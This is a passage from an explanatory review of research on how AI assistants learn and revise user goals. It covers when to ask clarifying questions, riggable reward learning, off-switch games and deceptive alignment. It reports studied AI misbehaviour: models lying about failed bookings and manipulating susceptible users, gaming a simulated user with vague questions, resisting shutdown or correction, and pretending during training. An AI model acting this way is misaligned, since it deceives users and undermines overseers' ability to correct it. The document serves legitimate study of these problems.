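| Never asks | 27.5 | 28.6 | 0 |
| Standard prompting (ReAct) | 36.1 | 36.8 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask | 44.1 | 42.9 | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1 | 50.8 | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5 | 49.5 | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8 | 56.0 | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knows every preference | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0 |

REVOIR with examples beat the fine-tuned policy by 13 to 15 points and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. The figure for new users is fairer, because the examples in the prompt covered the familiar users.

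The rule for asking doesn't explain all of this improvement. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each possible preference. Another version used the same rule but gave weights to whole lists of preferences, and without examples it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than standard prompting. The calculated value of a question depends on the agent's beliefs about the user's preferences, which a language model can estimate poorly. REVOIR also stopped after about two questions, even though each one carried a penalty of only 0.0005. An agent that knew every preference scored 65.5%, so REVOIR probably underestimated how much it still had to learn.

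### More reasoning, fewer questions

More reasoning may not help a model recognize when it needs to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, using ReAct, a standard method that alternates reasoning with actions. Above the low setting, the model asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer to the question as it understands it, rather than to check whether it has understood.

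Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, using some reasoning and asking no questions, outscored every method that could ask them. When a user asked who had played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions. The grading favoured this approach because it didn't penalise length, but a list is a reasonable alternative to a question for someone who doesn't mind a longer answer.

Stronger models also choose their questions badly. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks in a web browser. Simulated users of different ages and backgrounds rephrased the instructions, often leaving things out. Average task completion fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the rephrased ones. The models asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of the questions were about a requirement the user had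 left out.

Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question didn't recover the loss. In 60% of the runs that lost points, the agent worked on what the user had asked for but got it wrong, and asking a question may not prevent that kind of mistake. In another 11%, the user had told the agent to stop, for instance before sending an offer, and the automatic check counted the unfinished task as a failure.

### Less uncertainty without a better result

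Many systems choose the question that will most reduce their uncertainty. The usual measure is *information gain*, the expected fall in entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits. Suppose the robot with the hook also doesn't know which of four mugs is the woman's favourite. Asking about the mug would remove 2 bits of uncertainty, and asking about the wall only 0.88. But every mug fits the hook, so learning her favourite wouldn't change what the robot does, whereas asking about the wall is worth 0.3.

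Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of REVOIR that maximised information gain but was otherwise the same. When the first answer was final, this version's best correctness score was 0.540, with 5.3 questions. With larger budgets it asked up to nine questions but did no better. The original reached 0.551 with 4.4 questions. The difference in quality is small, so the main benefit of considering the result is that the user answers fewer questions. When users could correct the answers, the information-gain version's best score was slightly higher, 0.577 against 0.569, but it took nearly twice as many questions and corrections.

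An assistant that considers only the result can also ask too few questions. In the old kitchen, asking why the mugs belonged on the lower left shelf would not have helped the robot put them away that day, because every answer led to the same shelf. The reason mattered only once the carpenter moved the cabinets. REVOIR's reward covers a single conversation, so an assistant using it would not have asked. To learn goals that outlast the task, an assistant would have to consider tasks that might come later when it estimates how useful an answer would be.

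### Training a model to weigh the cost

REVOIR runs many simulations before each decision. A trained model can make the decision directly, and Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained one that takes the cost of asking as an input. Asked how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, the model can guess that the user means the men's team, answer for both the men's and the women's teams, or ask which one the user means. Its reward is

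R = accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (words in the answer)

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The prompt states α and β, so someone listening while driving could have a high β, and someone who dislikes being questioned could have a high α.

The researchers generated many conversations between the assistant and a simulated user under different penalties. For each query and pair of penalties, they found the sequence of choices with the highest average reward across the query's possible meanings, then trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Averaging matters because a guess that happens to be right earns a high reward, and training on it would teach the model to guess.

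The table shows how often each model asked a question as the penalty for asking rose. The two Gemini models received the penalties in their prompts but no training.

| Model | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the cost of asking rose. The trained model correctly asked less often, even at costs it hadn't seen in training, but many of its individual decisions were wrong. When raising the cost from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was best, the trained model switched correctly in 45% of cases on general-knowledge questions and 62% on questions about financial documents.

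How often a model asks is therefore a poor measure of its judgement. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a model trained to estimate the value of clarification. The model asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it was right about whether a question was needed in 84.0% of all cases, vague and clear. Methods that asked at similar rates could differ substantially in how often they were right. Some tests now penalise both needless questions and failures to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes HiL-Bench as one such test.

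### Training for people who lose patience

People rarely say how much each question bothers them, and just stop answering. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant for this situation on requests for images. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

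One simulated user answered everything. The other ran out of patience after *p* questions, with

P(*p* ≤ *n*) = (*n*/*B*)^1.5

where *B* is the most questions the assistant may ask. With this formula, the user becomes more likely to quit as the conversation goes on. The researchers expected that practice with the impatient user would teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first.

When the assistant could ask the patient user one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from asking better questions, not from guessing better. Training with the impatient user brought no clear advantage, even when the user in the test was also impatient. In that test, the assistant trained with the impatient user recovered 65.9% of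 the details, compared with 69.1% for the one trained with the patient user.

When the two assistants could choose how many questions to ask, both asked too few, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. A likely reason is that training had fixed the number of questions, so they had practised choosing questions but not deciding when to stop.

The researchers then ran a preregistered study with 76 people. Each participant looked at a photograph, described it, and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked before a program generated an image. Participants answered 2.81 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one. They also finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and their images were closer to the photograph. But the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer each, and the answers about 17 words longer, so participants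 read and wrote more in total.

This is good evidence that a skill learned from simulated users can help real ones. But the simulation didn't predict the drop in the number of answers. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they feel they have said enough, whereas their simulated user's patience didn't depend on what it had left to say.

### Vague questions that paid

An assistant in training can also learn to exploit the simulated user. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to step in during customer-service tasks and question the customer when the main agent lacked information. The reward measured how much each exchange helped the model predict the customer's true goal, which the researchers had in writing:

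R = ln P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − ln P(goal | conversation)

Both terms are averages over the tokens of the written goal. In one case, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of trainers and settle the price difference with a particular gift card. Asking how the customer wanted to pay scored 0.65, because the reply included the card's number. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange scored −0.05, and asking nothing would have scored 0.

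In early runs, the model learned to ask "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" repeatedly. The simulated user had been told to cooperate and reveal its goal gradually, so it revealed more each time the model asked a vague question. The model earned high rewards without learning to recognise what information was missing. Deng and colleagues then switched to a stricter simulated user for training, which answered such questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked" and gave details only when asked a specific, relevant question.

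After this change, the trained model raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, asking 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model almost five times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the rate to 23.0%. The researchers tested with the original, cooperative user, so these figures don't measure how the model would do with customers who volunteer nothing. Missing information wasn't the main obstacle, at least for the weaker agents. One of them succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without clarification and in only 18% when the customer explained everything at the start.

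Allowing that agent more questions raised its success rate only up to a point, after which the rate levelled off or fell. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports a similar limit in software tasks, where extra questions brought in irrelevant or unusable information that offset their benefit. It also considers whether the user can answer. A programmer's client may know what a page should do but not which database it should use, so asking about the database would waste effort.

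### What simulated users cannot show

Simulated users are convenient because they are given the goal and never tire, but both traits distort estimates of when an agent should ask. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the customer's place in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The best simulator scored 76.0 for resemblance to human users, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The simulators tended to give complete information early, which makes questions look less necessary than they are. They showed little real uncertainty, which makes answers look more reliable than they are. They also adapted to the agent's mistakes without objecting, so they are a poor guide to whether a person will correct a wrong action.

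The results also depend on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing this model moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Compared with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

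REVOIR has been checked against human judgement only to a limited extent. Annotators who read finished conversations agreed with the simulated user about whether the last answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. But they rejected only 8 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, so real people might offer fewer corrections than the experiments assumed. REVOIR still performed well when a simulated user dismissed a fifth of its questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess", although real inattention may be less random.

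Researchers choose the penalty for asking a question in a simulation, so the simulation can't show how much a question burdens a real person. A simulated user's goal is also a fixed text, so a question can only bring out what someone has already written. A real person's goal can change when she is asked about it. When the robot asks about the hook, for example, the woman might realise that she would rather have a low shelf. The human studies leave out such changes too, because Zhou and colleagues gave their participants a customer's goal to act out, and Pranav M R and colleagues gave theirs a photograph to match.

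## Deciding how much of the goal to leave open

If the woman decides she would rather have a low shelf than a hook, the robot builds the shelf only if its designers let new guidance keep revising its goal. If they fixed the goal at the end of training, it puts up the hook.

Leaving the goal open lets a robot correct or update it later. The lessons in the old kitchen were consistent with more than one goal, so a robot that stopped learning after that week could have kept the wrong one permanently. Even the right goal can go out of date, as it did when her shoulder healed. But an open goal can also change for the worse, especially if the robot can influence the guidance it learns from.

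### Choosing whom to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn their reward function while they pursue it. Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to choose and treats the answer as final. If the parent says "banker", the child adopts a reward function that pays 10. If the parent says "doctor", the child adopts one that pays 1, because the example assumes that rewards come more easily in banking. The child then looks for the policy π with the highest value:

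V(π) = Σ P(*h* | π) · Σ P(R | *h*) · R(*h*)

Here *h* is a complete history of what the child did and heard, and P(R | *h*) is the probability that the child ends up with reward function R after that history. The policy affects the history, and the history determines the reward function, so the child can choose its actions to get a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks the mother and learns nothing about which career is right. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*, because the learner's actions change which reward function it can expect to end up with. In an *unriggable* process, the probability-weighted average of the possible reward functions is the same whatever the learner does. In an *uninfluenceable*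 process, facts about the world determine the reward function, and the learner can only discover those facts.

| What the child believes before asking | Effect of choosing a parent | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | None on average, but it decides the outcome when they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
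| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | It decides the outcome | Riggable |

A learner that can rig the process may accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both the banker and doctor reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Yet asking the father would have scored better under either function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also show that for any riggable process, a suitable swap or rescaling of the reward functions would lead the best policy to make one.

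The revising robot has similar choices every day. If her answers set its goal, it could wait until evening to ask its questions, when she is tired and likely to say that anywhere will do.

Unriggable learning can still go wrong. In another example, a coin flip decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its colour wins. Before the flip, it can reverse the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, there is an even chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rewards and then loses on purpose.

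### Serving the wishes she would have had

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their remedy with an envelope that holds a reward function. If the agent has to maximise the function someone put in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence what that function is. If it has to maximise whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can write the contents itself. They propose having it maximise what someone *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own note, but it would learn nothing from that note about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

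They tested the idea on a small simulated grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies one step north of the agent, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies one step south. The father is one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. Each step costs 0.1. The standard agent gives each career a weight of one half until it hears an answer, then adopts the first one it hears. The counterfactual agent's goal is set by the answer the mother would give if the agent walked straight to her. They also used that answer to calculate the true reward for both agents.

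| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

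In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but her answer doesn't count until the agent hears it, so it makes a pointless trip. In the second row, it can predict her answer and avoids asking for it. As long as it hasn't asked, the money counts for half of 10, which gives it a score of 4.9 by its own calculation. The test favours the counterfactual agent because the mother's answer is correct by definition. But it does show that the rule for turning answers into goals can make an agent act against the person's wishes even when the agent has every fact it needs.

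The remedy is hard to apply outside a grid. Armstrong and colleagues note that someone would have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely. They also conclude that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for the revising robot, because people want it for the very reason that they can modify its goal. The remedy could also make a robot ignore what people have really learned about their own preferences. If the robot once left mugs by the kettle, the woman might discover only then that she likes them there. A robot that served the wishes she would have had without it would ignore this preference.

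### Users whose approval is easy to win

The agents on the grid calculated which question was worth asking. A language model can learn to influence its teachers without such a calculation, because training on feedback reinforces whatever wins approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of training, the new model talked to more simulated users.

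The researchers created four situations in which harmful behaviour could earn a good rating. In one, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. In the other two, it learned to play down risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and to agree with extreme political opinions. The original model had mostly behaved well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

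Few people would reward a model for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background. It gave harmful encouragement only to them and appropriate advice to everyone else. This still happened when the background didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

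Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results:

- Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests, which made the model look safer than it was.
- A second model that removed harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task it stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.
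- Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Language models played all the users, and the researchers call some of the simulated users' behaviour unrealistic. The same harms appeared when the researchers trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update suggests that ordinary ratings can push a model in a similar direction, though not nearly as far.

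Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target, because the model usually knows nothing about them. A system learning one person's goal needs to know that person well, and it can use the same knowledge to win her approval.

### The off-switch game

A learner could also prevent a correction by disabling its off switch. As Russell points out, almost any fixed goal gives it a reason to, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether uncertainty about the goal would remove that reason. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off.

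Take the earlier case of drilling into the tiles by the kettle, with a 0.7 chance that the hole is worth 1 to the woman and a 0.3 chance that it is worth −2. Drilling at once was worth 0.1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits and she makes the right decision, she allows the good hole and prevents the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is the difference between waiting and its next best option:

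Δ = E[*p*(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the value of the action to her, and *p*(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead. Here Δ is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if she always decides correctly, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help and might harm. Her decision is valuable because, like the answer to a good question, it provides information the robot lacks. Waiting would not have this value if the switch tripped at random.

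But she may make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 0.7 − 1.3*e*, which is more than 0.1 as long as she errs less than 46% of the time. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the hole is a good idea, drilling at once is worth 0.97 and waiting is worth 0.99 − 1.01*e*. Waiting is then better only if she errs less than 2% of the time, so the robot would drill without waiting for someone who is right 97% of the time.

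If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive is

Δ = σ² · E[*p*′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

where *p*′(U) is how quickly her willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and good judgement on her part strengthen the incentive. A strong opinion on the robot's part weakens it, especially if she often disagrees.

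Sometimes the robot ought to override the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers also can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible so that it defers, because it would then be of little use. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty was accurate, and extra deference reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites related work by Milli and colleagues, who found that a robot can serve an imperfect person better by acting on her underlying preferences than by obeying every order.

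Later work has examined the game's other assumptions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the person's preferences with a machine-learning model. If the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if that model represents uncertainty, and many models don't. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI agent might not value learning, and that one that does might not be certain of learning people's actual preferences.

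### When the assistant knows something she doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

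| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, she can't tell which code it has. Her best rule is to stop it on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even an assistant that completely shares the goal of a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without asking her.

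The obvious remedy is for the person and the assistant to share what they have observed. If either can tell the other everything, the recipient can make every decision, and if the recipient is the person, the assistant can always defer. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial remedies, such as giving the person more information or allowing a limited exchange of messages, can make the best assistant defer less often, even though they never lower the best possible average result. A designer who cares about oversight for its own sake therefore can't rely on the shared reward to produce it.

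### A mistake in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers what happens when programmers make a mistake. In its example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble worth 2 − 52θ. The gamble is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the person knows which is correct. In a tenth of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign.

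The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends. But its formula values the gamble at either 2 or 54, and both are better than 1, so nothing it learns from the person can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the other cases can't make up for it.

Carey then added an off switch and tried several ways to make the robot respect it:

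- If the robot decides for itself whether to obey the switch, the faulty one ignores it.
- If programmers hard-code the robot to obey, the person can ask for the safe action and press the switch if the robot does something else. This is worth 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9 on average.
- If the robot can reach the gamble by a route that avoids the switch, the faulty one takes that route, and the average is negative again.
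- If shutting down earns the robot a large reward, the sound robots shut down too, and nobody gains anything.
- If shutting down earns exactly what the robot would have expected from carrying on, the outcome depends on a detail. A small cost for avoiding the switch makes the faulty robot accept it, but a small benefit, such as reusing its parts, makes the robot avoid it.

The games are artificial, but a wrong prior or a wrong classification of actions would cause the same trouble. The proofs about deference assume that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct given what it has seen, and people need an off switch most when an assumption like this has failed. Carey recommended a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The robot would also need a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thought this feasible, but six years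 later *Human Control* (2023) found that no algorithm yet gave a system a reason to accept corrections across plausible toy examples.

### A learner that expects to finish learning

A capable robot can foresee that its uncertainty will shrink as it learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains why this foresight could undermine deference long before the learning is complete. Suppose an AI considers three possible goals and starts to pursue one. When its programmers move towards the off switch, it concludes that it picked the wrong goal and that either of the other two could be right. Pursuing the right one would be worth 100, a compromise between the two would be worth 50, and people, who know which is right, would achieve 60 without the AI. Accepting shutdown is therefore better than attempting a compromise, but the AI could do better still by avoiding shutdown, studying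 people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursuing that goal for the full 100.

Designers can't solve this by making the uncertainty impossible to resolve. If no observation can reveal the right goal, people's behaviour can't reveal it either, so the AI has no reason to defer to them. It would pursue the average of the remaining goals.

The AI's refusal is dangerous if all three goals are wrong, though it might leave people better off if one of them is right. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that has learned that people care about colour but wrongly believes they want the universe full of paperclips. The AI asks people for their favourite colour, refuses to let them switch it off, and makes paperclips in that colour.

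The same article quotes an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose side the Arbital page represents. Russell objects that the AI could become certain of such a goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. With a sensible prior, he argues, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Even if it ended up with a slightly wrong goal that gave people 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably be far better off than without the AI.

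Yudkowsky replies that the AI doesn't need to be certain. It stops investigating once gathering more evidence isn't worth the effort, and it can protect itself now because it foresees reaching that point. Yudkowsky thinks any learning rule that people know how to write would by then have given the AI a goal far from what they value. Nobody would need to switch off an AI built with a perfect rule, but if the rule were missing one line, the AI wouldn't let anyone restore it.

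Astral Codex Ten concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong view of people's goals that nobody can correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result gives Yudkowsky's worry some support, since even unlimited observation can't separate people's goals from their biases without the right assumptions. Russell's 99.9% also describes results, and a goal that looks almost right on paper but leaves out something important could fall far short of it. However, Yudkowsky's argument concerns an AI that plans far ahead and can resist its programmers, and a robot still working out where the mugs go is far from having learned everything it can.

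One proposal does not rely on uncertainty about the goal. *The Veto Variable* describes Thornley's idea of training agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Such an agent could care a great deal about what it does while it is running, but not about when someone switches it off. The agent would be easier to stop, but it would still need some way to learn what people want.

### Storing a goal or pointing to it

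All these arguments depend on designers being able to install the goal or learning rule they intend. Designers can't write either one directly into a neural network. The network learns how to revise its goal during training, and what it learns may differ from what its designers wanted.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) considers networks that have learned to search for ways to achieve an objective. Such a network might do exactly what its training rewards for different reasons:

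| Name in the paper | How the network holds the training objective | Kitchen version |
|---|---|---|
| Internal alignment | It has become the network's own objective | The robot aims to keep things within her reach |
| Corrigible alignment | The network knows about it, and its own objective points to that knowledge | The robot aims at whatever she wants and keeps finding out what that is |
| Deceptive alignment | The network knows about it but has a different objective | The robot aims to fill the lower left shelf, but uses other shelves while it expects that doing otherwise would lead to retraining |

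The internally aligned robot resembles the reach robot. It has no reason to change its objective when it learns something new, which is good only if the objective is right. The corrigibly aligned robot resembles the revising robot, but its pointer is to whatever the training rewarded. If the reward came from thumbs-ups, the robot would seek thumbs-ups. Researchers have begun to measure this tendency.

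The paper explains deceptive alignment with a grid on which training rewards an agent for reaching corner A, while the agent's objective is to reach corner B. The agent gets five attempts, and training can change it only after the first two. If it goes to B on the first attempt, training changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two attempts, its objective stays the same, and it can reach B on the last three. An agent that knows all this and cares about all five attempts will therefore go to A until training ends.

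An agent gains by pretending only if it has an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights, some understanding of what the training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of change will eventually pass. A language model could plausibly get that understanding from its data, but it is less clear when training would produce an objective that extends so far ahead.

The paper suggests that pressure to act quickly would favour internal alignment, because a network that has internalised the objective doesn't have to spend time working out what it is. Pressure to keep the network simple would favour the other two outcomes, because the network can look up details of the objective in its surroundings instead of storing them all. Timing also matters. Corrigible alignment needs a model of the training objective to point to, but once a far-sighted network has such a model, it can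 start to behave perfectly for its own reasons, and training then puts little pressure on its objective to change.

The paper calls this analysis speculative. It identifies meta-learning as the existing research closest to producing such networks, and training a robot to learn from corrections is meta-learning. But none of the assistants in the meta-learning experiments described earlier needed a long-term objective to do well. The fruit collector, for example, only had to work out what its partner wanted in the current game.

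### Updating desires too much or too little

Designers also have to decide how long training should keep changing a system's goals. A system can learn new facts without changing its goals. The robot, for example, has to keep learning where things are, but its designers could fix its goals at any point.

If the desires never stop changing, they get closer to whatever earns reward, including mistakes in the reward. Suppose the woman complains only about broken glasses she finds. A robot that keeps adjusting its desires to her complaints may come to care about hiding breakages instead of preventing them.

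Stopping training early is a standard remedy in machine learning when a model has begun to fit errors in its data, but it works only if the model learns the right lesson first. The robot here may first learn "don't let her find broken glass", which fits her complaints at least as well as "don't break glasses". Stopping early also makes the result depend on which desires happened to form first.

Even a good desire can cause trouble once its designers prevent it from changing. Suppose the robot has learned to keep things within her reach, and she buys a tool for grabbing things from high shelves. It is now unclear whether the top shelf counts as within reach. She could decide by thinking about how tired her arm gets, but the robot has only the pattern it learned in a kitchen without such a tool. Alignment researchers disagree about how badly a powerful AI could go wrong when it extends a familiar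 concept to a new situation. Some expect a gradual drift that people could live with, while others expect a catastrophe.

A more selective approach would let only some experiences change the desires. The robot might learn from her reaction when she has seen what it did, but ignore her silence when she hasn't. In the booking experiment, this rule would have excluded praise from users who couldn't see that the booking had failed. It wouldn't have helped with the therapy chatbot, whose users could see what they were praising.

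A capable system might also protect its desires from change on its own, much as someone who has never smoked might refuse a first cigarette for fear of wanting more. The agent on the grid that avoided both parents did something similar. Whether this is good depends on whether the existing desires deserve protection.

The designers can leave some parts of the goal more open than others. A single remark from the woman can be enough to change where the mugs go. The rules about whose remarks count, and about whether she was in a position to judge, should be much harder to change. Carey's module would keep the off switch out of the learning altogether. The designers would have to get these fixed parts right before the robot arrived in her kitchen, but they would have far less to check than in a complete description of what she wants.

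## Testing whether a system learned the goal or the outcome

Training may produce a different robot from the one the designers planned, whichever parts of the goal they leave open, and a week of well-placed mugs won't reveal the difference. To find out, a tester needs a situation in which the intended goal and a rival explanation predict different behaviour. The carpenter created one by accident when he rehung the cabinets. A good test changes only what separates the two explanations. If the carpenter had also dimmed the lights and replaced the mugs with paper cups, nobody could have told which change the robot was responding to. The tester also has to check that the robot can still do the job, because a dropped mug is no evidence about which shelf the robot was aiming for.

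### Two kinds of failure

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of failure by whether an agent stays competent when the situation changes. In a capability failure, the agent stops doing anything sensible. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it keeps its skills but appears to pursue a different reward from the one that trained it. The same behaviour scores well on both rewards in training, but in the new situation the agent scores well on the other reward and badly on the training reward. This can happen even if the training reward was entirely correct.

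Langosco and colleagues also give a formal way to tell the failures apart. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals, with how probable the path would be if the agent were following fixed habits. On a small grid, they calculated a probability above 0.999 that an agent was goal-directed when its path led reliably to the target's old position. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, where researchers mostly have to judge competence by watching the agent.

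*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation with at most a little further tuning. A robot whose arm is too short to reach the right-hand shelf would not meet this condition. Neither definition requires the system to represent a goal internally.

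### The coin experiment

Langosco and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration using CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, but the levels varied enough in other ways for the agent to learn to cope with new ones. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

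The share of coins collected is a misleading measure of whether an agent learned to seek the coin, because a character running to the right picks up many coins by chance. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so the researchers also watched it play. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

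The agent ignored the coin, so it could have learned either to go right or to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time.

Another of their agents had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, the agent went for the gem in 89% of the trials that counted. A test like this can show which criterion a system follows, but not which one its designers meant. The training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered, so whether choosing the gem was a mistake depends on which one the designers cared about.

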